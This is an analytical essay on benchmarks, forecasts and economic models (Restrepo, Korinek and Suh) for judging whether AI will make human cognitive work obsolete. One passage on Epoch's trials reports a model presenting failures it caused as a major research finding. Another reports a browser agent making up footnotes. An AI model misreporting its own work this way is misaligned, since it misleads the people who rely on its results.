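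Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Work can be acceptable to a client without being at least as good as a freelancer's. A client might turn down a slightly clumsy ring design at $200 but take it at $5. The index would count that project as a failure, even though the freelancer would have lost the job. AI could therefore displace many freelancers while still scoring low on the index.

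*Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the test, reported an automation rate of 2.5 percent for the best AI agent, or six of 240 projects. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* had reported 15.8 percent (38 projects) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

Some of that increase probably comes from a better setup. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticized each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. But better conditions weren't enough by themselves, since an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, had much more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4 percent.

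### Why the same model scored 85 and 6 percent

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by experts | Past freelance projects |
| Number | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, graphics |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score by mid-2026 | 84.9% | 15.8% |

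Length probably explains little of the gap, even though the freelance projects take people four times as long. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. MIT's study of job tasks also found that length made little difference.

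File types seem much more important. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as office documents. The freelance projects had to produce something evaluators could judge by eye or ear, so the index contains a lot of design, animation and sound. AI agents are worse at this kind of work, partly because they have to operate complicated graphical software. The test computers also run Linux, which lacks some standard programs, such as Photoshop.

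One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures.

The choice of projects therefore largely determines the score. A model would lose few points on GDPval for being unable to design a ring, or on the Remote Labor Index for being unable to write a report. Neither test is a random sample of cognitive work, so neither 85 nor 6 percent is an estimate of how much of that work AI can do.

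Both tests grade similarly, comparing the AI's work with one professional's and accepting a tie. But Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how graders compare the work, or whether they judge it as a paying customer would or by its appearance. The index's evaluators are at least instructed to think like a reasonable client.

Both tests give the AI nearly everything it needs, so a difference in context doesn't explain the gap either. This setup is fairly realistic for freelancers, who often start with only a brief and some files, but less so for office workers, who have to know which of many files matter and what their boss decided last month. GDPval's high scores may therefore exaggerate what AI can do in an office.

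A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, by the company Mercor, consists of banking, consulting and law tasks in which the relevant documents are hidden among unrelated ones. The tasks take people only about two hours, but in February 2026 the best model scored 30 percent, compared with 74 percent on GDPval. Messy files may explain part of the gap, but Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, and the scoring is different, so we can't tell how large a part.

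### Trying to automate one's own job

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, argues that even the best benchmarks are poor early warnings of job loss. Ho observes that models caught up with GDPval's experts within months, but the economic effects stayed small. His explanation is that researchers need tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with clear endings, while real jobs contain many untidy ones.

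The small effects are weak evidence for this, because an early warning is supposed to come before the event and employers can take years to adopt something that works. Ho also tried an alternative that gives better evidence. He picked three tasks from his own work, let AI agents attempt them, and asked whether he would use the results.

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
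- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again.
- ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article from Google Docs to a publishing site, which takes a person about two hours along with posting it on Epoch's own site. It moved the main text correctly and made up the footnotes.

Ho gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance of succeeding at the last of them by about the start of 2029. He still didn't expect to lose his job by then, because he would move to work that AI couldn't do yet. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

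Epoch later turned this into a larger test. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of an employee's requirements that the AI's work meets, and 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

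Meeting 65 percent of the requirements doesn't mean those models were 65 percent of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements they missed may be the hardest. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Such a report could meet most of the requirements and still be worse than no report.

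A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. That fits Ho's argument, since even the two models that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results weren't good enough for the job.

The finding that AI failed every task is less striking because Epoch removes tasks that AI can do. Before the October results, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the test will always show AI failing, even after AI has taken over most of the original list. To measure progress toward obsolescence, Epoch would have to keep the tasks that AI has passed and count them as passed.

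The test also covers a single small organization whose staff set the standard. Ho suggested that economists, lawyers and others run the same trial on their own work. If a few hundred offices did this every year, each with a fixed list of tasks, the results would be much better evidence about cognitive work in general than anything available now. But someone would have to stop the offices from raising their standards as the machines improved.

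### Betting on the Remote Labor Index

Forecasters can bet on these scores. Manifold's market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* resolves to the highest automation rate that Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety officially reports by the end of 2026. In early 2026, traders thought the final score was about as likely to be below 30 percent as above it.

This question is much clearer than whether AI has "taken" half of all jobs, because the source is public, the unit is a completed project, and a recession can't change the result. People also seem to forecast benchmarks well. In a survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI helped analyze, the median forecast for a difficult mathematics test at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure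 was about $30 billion. Forecasters may therefore answer a clear question about a test score accurately without learning much about the economy.

Even this market's rules could be disputed. The AI's computing may not cost more than a person's wages for the same work, which is stricter than the expert panel's limit of five times the human cost. To apply the rule, the judge ranks the projects by human cost. If the AI completes 38 of 240, its budget is the total human cost of the 38 cheapest, plus the cost of the 38th cheapest for each of the other 202.

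If that 38th project cost $60, the AI could spend at most $60 per project on average. But the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. It didn't say how much the model actually spent, so it's unclear whether the record of 15.8 percent counts. Under the market's rules, the forecaster Eli Lifland settles such disputes.

Small differences between reports can also affect how a question resolves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. Both numbers fall in the market's range of 10 to 20 percent, but the resolution of a question with a threshold of 16 percent could have depended on which number was used.

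Human grading makes the index slow and expensive, but replacing the graders with AI would make it unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the score from human graders. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so its scores could be used to determine which model is best, but not whether any model has reached 80 percent.

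A few traders in Manifold's market *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* gave 2027 a 65 percent chance when the best score was still 2.5 percent. The market resolves to "2030 or later" if the rate hasn't reached 80 percent by the end of 2030, so someone who expects it to get there in 2030 and someone who expects it never to would choose the same answer.

### A client whose machine always passes

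Even if an AI passed all 240 projects, clients would still have to pay for the AI and for checking its work. If the AI used all of Fable 5's $150 limit, checking would have to cost less than $50 for the total to stay below the median project price of $200.

Lower AI prices would help, but they wouldn't reduce the cost of checking the work. The news site Briefly quotes OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.2 did GDPval tasks for less than 1 percent of what experts cost. The same sentence says the model can help "when paired with human oversight". At $75 an hour, an expert would cost $525 for a seven-hour task, and the model would cost less than $5.25. Paying the expert to check the result for half an hour would add $37.50, more than seven times the cost of the model.

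Clients couldn't safely skip the checks just because the score was perfect. An AI that fails one project in 100 still has about a 9 percent chance of passing 240 in a row. A 1 percent failure rate hardly matters for an advertisement, but if a builder will follow a floor plan, it might be worth paying someone to measure the room again.

That person may also be valuable for taking responsibility. If an architect's drawing puts a wall in the wrong place, the client can demand that the architect fix it or pay for the damage. If the client made the drawing with AI, the client may have to pay. Some people could therefore keep earning a fee for taking responsibility for work that machines did, and they could be a small remnant of the profession or a large part of it. An automation rate can't show how many there would be, because it measures only whether the files were good enough.

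Much cognitive work also never goes to freelancers. The index leaves out work that involves talking with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The projects it does include begin after someone has decided what to buy. For the tree-care advertisement, the company had already decided to advertise, chosen an animated video and recorded the voiceover. Brand and Burnham expect that if scores became very high, people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

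In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They prefer fields where the best AI is most valuable, such as chip design and trading, and note that many tasks don't justify the price of a top model. Their approach makes sense for comparing top models, but a test of obsolescence has to include ordinary work, especially work for which AI is too expensive, because people might keep those jobs.

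The tests may also go out of date before they can be used to tell whether human cognitive labor is obsolete. More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on web research, and about 5 percent are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that everyone can look up what happened.

OpenAI has also stopped featuring the original score. In July 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used chess-style Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, an outside version of the test. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means its work should beat GPT-5.5's about 81 percent of the time. But Brand and Burnham note that the outside version, as it stood in February, compared models only with each other, so its ratings can't show whether either model beats a person. The results for professional work in OpenAI's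 *GPT-6 Astra*, from later in the year, don't include GDPval, so a bet on the next official win-or-tie score might never resolve.

If the Remote Labor Index is replaced, the Manifold market on it will use the newest official version. This allows the question to still be resolved, but it can reverse the answer. If the best AI scored 90 percent on the old projects and 20 percent on harder ones published later, the market would resolve using the lower score, even though the AI hadn't become any worse. Anyone writing a question about obsolescence should instead name one version and pay people to keep grading AI work on it.

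## A model in which machines can do everything and people still earn wages

People might still have jobs even if an AI could pass every test of paid work, because computing capacity used for one job can't be used for another at the same time. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) uses this idea to model an economy in which machines become able to do all valuable work and people still earn wages, but the labor share of income falls toward zero. If the model is right, employers may never stop paying for human cognitive labor, even if output would hardly fall without human workers.

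### Work, compute and replication costs

The model contains a long but finite list of kinds of work, and people or computers can do each of them. The total amount of any one kind is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*

Here *L* is the amount of work people do, *Q* is the compute assigned to the work, and *α* is the replication cost, the compute needed to match one person. If matching a translator takes 100 units of compute, then 1,000 units do the work of ten translators. If no machine can do the work, *α* is infinite.

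The model assumes that AGI arrives and that total compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. AGI's arrival here means that the replication cost of every kind of work becomes finite and eventually settles at a fixed value.

AGI in this sense makes it possible to replace everyone, but doing so may not be sensible. If matching one therapist took an entire data center, AGI would exist and patients would still see human therapists. Restrepo includes physical work by assuming that computers can control machinery. He also argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a "human touch". An AI therapist that knew a patient perfectly and never got tired might win over people who now insist on a human.

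He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work also grows without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include energy, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both the amount of the work and the value of an extra unit stay limited. He suggests literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

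The word "bottleneck" can be confusing. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, who discussed the paper in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, report that people at the conference on the paper wanted a different term. They were used to "bottleneck" meaning the one step AI couldn't do. In this model, bottlenecks are instead the work that machines are certain to take on.

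The model has five main results:

- Machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work.
- People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.
- Output becomes the sum of what compute and people contribute, and it grows in line with compute.
- Wages approach the value of the compute that would replace the worker, or something less.
- The labor share approaches zero.

### Where the wage comes from

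The reasoning is easiest to follow if all work is a bottleneck, so that computers do some of everything. A person who does one unit of work then saves *α* units of compute, which can go to other work. This lets us convert every worker into compute and add the result to what the computers provide. The model also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every kind of work gives twice as much output. Output is therefore proportional to the combined total:

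*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + human compute)

*Y* is output, *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, and *A* is the extra output from one more unit of compute. Human compute is the sum of all workers' replication costs when each worker does the work with the highest replication cost they can manage. In a competitive market workers earn what they add to output, so the wage is *A* × *α*.

Suppose one unit of output takes a day of translation and a day of bookkeeping. Computers need 100 units of compute to do the translation and 50 to do the bookkeeping, or 150 in total. A translator's day of work therefore saves 100 units of compute, which is enough to make two-thirds of a unit of output, so that is the translator's daily wage. A bookkeeper earns one-third of a unit. With ten translators and ten bookkeepers, human compute, the amount needed to replicate a day of everyone's work, is 1,500 units.

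| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 15,000 | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 150,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 1% |

Compute grows a hundredfold and nobody's wage changes. Wages stay positive because workers save compute, which is always valuable because it has other uses. The labor share falls because total wages stay at 10 while output keeps growing. In the last row, output would drop by only 1 percent if all 20 workers quit. Restrepo contrasts this with today's economy, which he says would collapse if half of us stopped working.

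The wage also can't exceed the value of the compute the worker saves. If a translator asked for 0.8 units of output, an employer could rent 100 units of compute for 0.67 instead. Supplementary work done only by people pays less than this limit, because so many people are available to do it that hiring them costs less than using compute.

Better algorithms change these wages only if they change the replication cost of one job relative to the other. If the replication cost of translation fell to 50, translators and bookkeepers would each earn half a unit, which is a 25% pay cut for translators and a 50% raise for bookkeepers. But if both replication costs halved, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and cost twice as much to rent, and wages wouldn't change.

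Total wages in the example are the same as they would be without machines, since ten translators and ten bookkeepers could make ten units of output by themselves. Restrepo shows that, in general, total wages can't end up lower than in an economy with no compute, though particular workers can still end up worse off. If total wages were lower, a representative group of workers could set up a "no-AGI zone", produce things the old way, and earn the old wages.

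Human wages stay positive in this model partly because it leaves out the overhead of employing a person. If a translator saves compute worth 0.67 but adds 0.7 in overhead, no employer would want the translator even for free. Andrey Fradkin makes a similar objection in the podcast, doubting that a person could add anything, on balance, to an automated chip factory.

### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage might seem to imply that there will always be some essential work that only people do, and that the value of this work will grow with the economy.

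In the example, this would mean machines did all the bookkeeping and people all the translation. Ten translators would limit output to ten units a day, however many computers the economy had. Moving some compute into translation would remove the limit, so machines would end up doing both. People can have essential work to themselves only while machines cannot do it, or while there is too little compute to make replacing people worthwhile.

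Restrepo points out that only one country has to specialize in David Ricardo's original example of comparative advantage, which has two countries and two goods. A large enough country makes both goods and so sets their relative price. In an economy full of AI, machines play the role of the large country. People still gain by trading with them, but at a price that depends on the resources machines would need to do the same work.

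Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares human workers to horses. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some work, as they did before the combustion engine, but the engine destroyed much of their economic value. People could likewise keep gaining from trade with machines even as those gains shrink.

### How fast the labor share could fall

The same formula limits how large the labor share can be once machines do all the bottleneck work:

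Labor share ≤ human compute / (*Q* + human compute)

Restrepo roughly equates one person with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, based on estimates for the human brain, and puts the combined capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹. Eight billion people then amount to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second, which is 8,000 to 8 million times what the computers can do. The limit is currently above 99.9 percent, so it rules out almost nothing.

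For the limit to fall to 1 percent, computers would need 99 times the capacity of all the people combined. If compute doubled every year, this would take about 20 years using the low figure for a person's capacity and 30 using the high one. The limit would take 13 to 23 years to fall to 50 percent, then less than seven more to fall to 1 percent.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The figure for today's computers comes from an estimate for early 2023, so the wait should be counted from then. If compute doubled every two years instead, the wait would be 40 to 60 years. Replicating someone's work might take far less computing than their brain does, and a thousandfold difference would bring the date about ten years closer. The actual labor share could be well below the limit, because supplementary work pays less than its ceiling.

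### A similar model in which wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially over time. Once machines can do a task, one unit of capital (which includes computers and robots) does as much of it as one unit of labor.

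At first, automation raises wages because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and those tasks become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. But eventually too many people compete for too few tasks. Labor stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches *K* / (*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor. With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, that point is 91 percent. In one example with these amounts, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent well before full automation.

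After that, people and machines do some of the same tasks and output is *A* × (*K* + *L*). This is Restrepo's formula with a replication cost of 1 for all work. A worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise about as fast as output, roughly 2% a year |
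| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the complexity of human work is bounded, so machines eventually reach the hardest task. In the other two, there is always a harder task. Wages can then rise forever, but only if capital accumulates fast enough to keep labor scarce. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep rising in the long run if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wages eventually fall to what capital earns, even though some tasks always remain for people.

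Several assumptions separate the two models:

| | Restrepo | Korinek and Suh |
|---|---|---|
| Work to automate | A finite list | Either bounded in complexity or with an endless tail |
| Wages compared with | An economy with no compute | The peak during the transition |
| Replication cost | Differs between kinds of work | The same for every automated task |
| Role of each task | Bottleneck or supplementary | Always a bottleneck |
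| Growth of compute or capital | Assumed | Depends on how much people save |

The first row determines whether wages can rise forever. If the tail of tasks is endless, machines eventually master any given task but never all of them, so wages can keep rising. If the list is finite, the ceiling on wages applies to everyone once machines can do the last task.

The second row explains most of the apparent contradiction about wages. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Wages "collapse" only from the high level they reach in between, which is compatible with a proof that total wages don't end up below those of an economy without compute.

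The peak is the more relevant comparison for people working today. In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

Wages can also fall suddenly in Restrepo's model. If a lack of better algorithms is holding back automation, workers whose skills machines can't yet replicate may earn far more than the ceiling. Their pay drops straight to the ceiling once machines can do every task those workers can. If a lack of compute is holding back automation instead, machines take over each worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that take the least compute to replicate, and total wages rise throughout. High and rising pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that its workers are safe.

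### Goods that only people can make

Thompson and colleagues object that for some work, no amount of compute is enough. Sports fans pay to see a human struggle and win, so it's hard to imagine a machine that replaces the athlete. The replication cost of such work is then infinite, so the first premise is false.

They add that this may not change the results on growth much. Output can still grow without limit if machines can do enough of the other work. But the ceiling no longer applies to the athletes, and the labor share might not approach zero. If households always spent a tenth of their income on work that only people can do, and all of it went to the workers, the labor share could never fall below 10 percent. If households spent a fixed sum instead, the share would still shrink toward zero as they got richer.

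The main question is therefore how spending on human work changes as people get richer. Korinek lists several reasons this demand might last, including authenticity, religion, and laws that require a human judge or company officer. He expects most of these reasons to weaken as laws change and younger customers grow up trusting machines. Seth Benzell, the other host of the podcast, gives an example that might last longer. In a Jewish ceremony for a firstborn son, the parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family, and a machine can't belong to that family.

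Benzell thinks there is a greater than 90 percent chance that the labor share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps from about 60 percent to between 5 and 20 percent. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that it will fall below 1 percent in that time. These estimates seem a more useful reading of the model than its literal limit, in which the labor share approaches zero only as compute becomes infinite.

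### Land, energy and raw materials

The proof that total wages don't fall requires labor and compute to be the only scarce inputs. Thompson and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because rare earths, energy and physical space could also limit output. People in a no-AGI zone would have to outbid AI companies for land and fuel. Benzell and Fradkin raise the same problem and add that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because AI would offer a better return.

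Restrepo concedes that the proof fails in this case. He replies that AI would also help expand the supply of things like energy, and that the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. This is true in his model, but it doesn't help someone who owns no land.

In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives 10 percent of income. Wages in the business-as-usual scenario, which rise forever in the original model, then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce. In another extension, AI speeds up research so much that wages recover and keep growing. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so we can't tell from the model which effect would be stronger.

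If this objection is right, the wage ceiling still holds, because employers can still choose a machine when it is cheaper than a person, but the guarantee about total wages no longer does. The labor share might also stop falling before it reaches zero, because a shortage of materials would eventually stop the growth of compute as well.

### Possible but not worth the money

Even where machines could replace people, using them may cost more than it saves. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

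They estimated the costs and savings of automating 414 visual tasks, from inspecting products to reading medical scans. Businesses would profit from automating tasks that account for only 23 percent of the wages they pay for this work. Even with free data, free computing and minimal engineering, the figure would rise to just 49 percent, because so many businesses are small. If a single system did each task for the entire US economy, the figure would be 88 percent.

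The newest estimate, from *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), is that individual businesses would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for about 11 percent of the pay for vision work. This is lower than the older study's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. In the older study, a business could only replace a person with an equally accurate machine, while in the newer one it can choose how accurate the machine should be and keep people for what the machine can't settle. Businesses often automate only part of the work, because going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy. Li and colleagues also find that the share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy.

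These results probably overstate the gap for most cognitive work. A language model is already close to a shared system, since its developer pays for the training once and rents the model to millions of customers. A bakery that wants a letter translated doesn't have to build a system, although it may still have to pay someone to check the translation.

Thompson and colleagues cite the 2024 study for the claim that human labor will remain cost-effective for decades in some vision tasks, even if the cost of automation halves every year. They also doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper that fast. For ordinary microprocessors, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, although AI chips have kept improving for longer.

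This is consistent with Restrepo's distinction between what machines can do and what is worth having them do, but it makes his model a poor guide to timing. In the model, the millionth hour of machine work takes as much compute as the first. Real systems have large upfront costs, so the ceiling on a wage depends on how many customers share those costs. The bakery's ceiling for checking ingredients is the cost of its own camera system, which is too far above its bakers' wages to affect them. If a supplier sold the same system to every bakery in the country, the ceiling could fall below those wages within a year or two, even if machines became no more capable.

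### What the indicators should show

If the theory holds, pay in an occupation shouldn't stay above the price of equivalent AI work for long. "Equivalent" means that employers accept the work in place of a person's, and the price includes checking it. If AI translation of that kind costs $200 a day, translators' daily pay plus the overhead of employing them should settle at $200 or less.

If translators still cost $300 a day ten years later, either clients don't regard the AI's work as equivalent, or the law or a long contract is keeping them from switching. If translators cost $100, the theory could still be right, because competition among them may be holding their pay below the ceiling. Low pay would also fit many other explanations, so testing the theory requires a record of AI prices to match the wage statistics. The benchmarks of paid work could provide one if they regularly published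 what each accepted project cost, including the checking.

The labor share should fall and keep falling as compute grows, but wages can still rise. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019.

Total employment doesn't have to fall in the model, because the model assumes that the number of workers is fixed and that wages adjust until everyone has work. Jobs can still disappear suddenly from one occupation when machines become able to do a task, but the workers move to other work. In practice, total employment could fall if a minimum wage or the overhead of employing people exceeded the model's ceiling on wages, or if people received enough income from capital to stop working. Neither high employment nor mass unemployment would therefore settle whether the theory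 is right.

The Manifold questions about jobs "taken by AI" depend on unemployment and participation, so they would resolve "no" in the last row of the translation example, where all 20 people have jobs. Asking whether a firm would pay anything for a human worker would also suggest that human labor wasn't obsolete, since each of them earns as much as ever. But a question about whether the labor share had fallen to 1 percent would resolve "yes". All three answers would be correct, so a forecaster has to decide in advance whether to call human labor obsolete in such a world.

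## Jobs and wages by occupation

If AI is making some kinds of cognitive work obsolete, the first signs should appear in particular occupations, long before national employment changes much. The platform Metaculus publishes forecasts of how many software developers, designers, nurses and other workers the United States will have in 2030 and 2035, and what some of them will earn. In December 2026, its forecasters expected the number of developers to fall while their median pay rose. The rise in median pay would not necessarily be good news for developers, because it could be a side effect of some of them losing their jobs.

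### How the questions resolve

Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, and nobody stakes money. Five professional forecasters also take part and have to explain their reasoning. The headline figure is the median forecast, weighted toward recent forecasts.

The answers to Metaculus' occupation questions will come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of US employers that covers about 830 occupations. A public source makes these questions much easier to settle than a vote on whether AGI exists would. But the government designed the survey to compare occupations at one point in time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis", and all of these questions compare one year with another.

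The figures are slow to show sudden job losses because each year's figures combine six surveys taken over three years. A single survey would be too small to give reliable figures for small occupations. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and half of them lose their jobs in January 2030. If the six surveys counted equally, the May 2030 figures would include only one survey taken after the losses and would show about 92,000 workers. The figure would fall to 75,000 in 2031 and wouldn't reach 50,000 until 2033. A question about 2030 would resolve at a loss of 8 percent when the actual loss was 50 percent. The bureau adjusts the older surveys to current total employment, so the real figures wouldn't follow this pattern exactly, but it acknowledges that sudden changes show up only gradually.

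The 2025 baseline has the same problem, because the May 2025 figures include answers from as early as November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. If an occupation shrank in 2023 and 2024, part of that decline will look as if it happened after 2025.

The list of occupations also changes. The bureau has used classifications dated 2000, 2010 and 2018, so another revision before 2035 seems likely. Under its rules, Metaculus will resolve the questions according to the 2025 classifications, if necessary with a crosswalk, a table that matches new categories to old ones. Somebody still has to decide where new kinds of work belong. Suppose there are 1,000 developers in 2025, and ten years later there are 800, plus 300 people in a new occupation who supervise AI coding agents. Developer employment has risen by 10 percent if the crosswalk counts those 300 as developers, but fallen by 20 percent if it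 doesn't.

The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so its count of translators does not fall when a client replaces a freelancer with AI.

### Fewer developers, higher pay

The table gives Metaculus' median forecasts for 2035 as of December 5, 2026. The ranges in brackets run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined forecast.

| Occupation | Change in jobs since 2025 | Change in median hourly wage since 2025 |
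|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −10.4% (−31.8 to +4.9) | +9.7% (−1.2 to +28.4) |
| Financial specialists | −9.7% (−26.8 to +3.6) | +10.0% (−1.4 to +24.7) |
| Services sales representatives | −8.8% (−27.2 to +3.1) | +5.2% (−3.4 to +16.7) |
| Designers | −7.9% (−25.7 to +6.2) | +4.2% (−5.9 to +16.2) |
| Registered nurses | +11.8% (+1.4 to +28.7) | +10.8% (+2.2 to +21.6) |
| All workers | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) | +3.0% (−4.1 to +11.3) |

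Metaculus' question about wages for all workers, *What will the percent change of the real hourly median wage*, adjusts for inflation. The forecasts for single occupations probably do too, since a 10 percent rise over ten years before inflation would be a large pay cut in real terms.

The forecast ranges are very wide. Forecasters see a one-in-four chance that developer jobs will fall by about a third or more, and a better than one-in-four chance that they will grow. They expect developer jobs to shrink by a tenth and nursing jobs to grow by more than a tenth, yet their wage forecasts for the two occupations are almost the same. So we couldn't tell from wages alone which of the two AI was displacing.

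If both median forecasts for developers came true, employers would spend almost as much on human developers as in 2025. With 10.4 percent fewer developers earning 9.7 percent more, total wages would be 0.896 × 1.097, or 98 percent of their 2025 level. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions and treats the median wage as the average.

One of the professional forecasters argues that occupations shrink slowly even when technology has overtaken them. The number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, by which time hardly anyone needed film developed. If those numbers come from OEWS, which pools three years of data, the decline would have looked more gradual than it was.

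Counting jobs also misses changes in hours. Metaculus' forecasters expect the average workweek to fall by about two hours, to 36.5, by 2035. Combined with 2.2 percent fewer jobs, that would reduce total hours worked by about 7 percent, so most of the decline in human labor wouldn't appear in employment figures. Figures for hours might also miss some of the decline because of what forecasters call "dark leisure", the time people spend on other things at work after AI has done their tasks.

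### If AI stopped improving

The jobs forecasts don't mention AI, so a recession or an aging population could account for the decline. To estimate AI's part in it, Metaculus added the question *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, which covers the same years but is "conditional on AI benchmark stagnation", meaning that AI stays at roughly its 2026 level. The population would age in that case too, so the difference between the two forecasts should be the effect of further AI progress.

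If progress stagnates, the median forecast for 2035 is a 0.7 percent rise in employment, compared with a 2.2 percent fall in the main forecast. With total employment of around 160 million, that 2.9-point difference is almost five million jobs. The difference is larger at the 25th percentile, where the forecast is −5.2 percent with stagnation and −11.3 percent in the main forecast. Forecasters apparently think further progress matters most for the risk of severe job losses.

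But forecasters mention that stagnation in AI could also bring an economic crash or a fall in the value of technology companies. Either would eliminate jobs, which would lower the employment forecast under stagnation and make AI's apparent effect smaller.

The comparison also leaves out the effect of existing AI, because job losses from it would be in both forecasts. One forecaster points out that costs can keep falling even if capabilities stall, so a model equivalent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 might run cheaply for hours in a few years. Employers would keep replacing people with it.

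The main forecast already allows for some chance of stagnation, which complicates the comparison. Suppose forecasters put that chance at 20 percent. If we treat the medians as averages, they must expect a fall of about 3 percent when AI keeps improving, which makes the difference 3.7 points instead of 2.9. The groups of forecasters also differ, with 61 people answering the main question and 48 the conditional one. Metaculus plans to compare the answers of its professional forecasters, who can answer both questions. Nobody will be able to check the estimated difference, though, because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

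On a separate question, the median forecast is that employment will fall by 1.2 percent even if real GDP grows.

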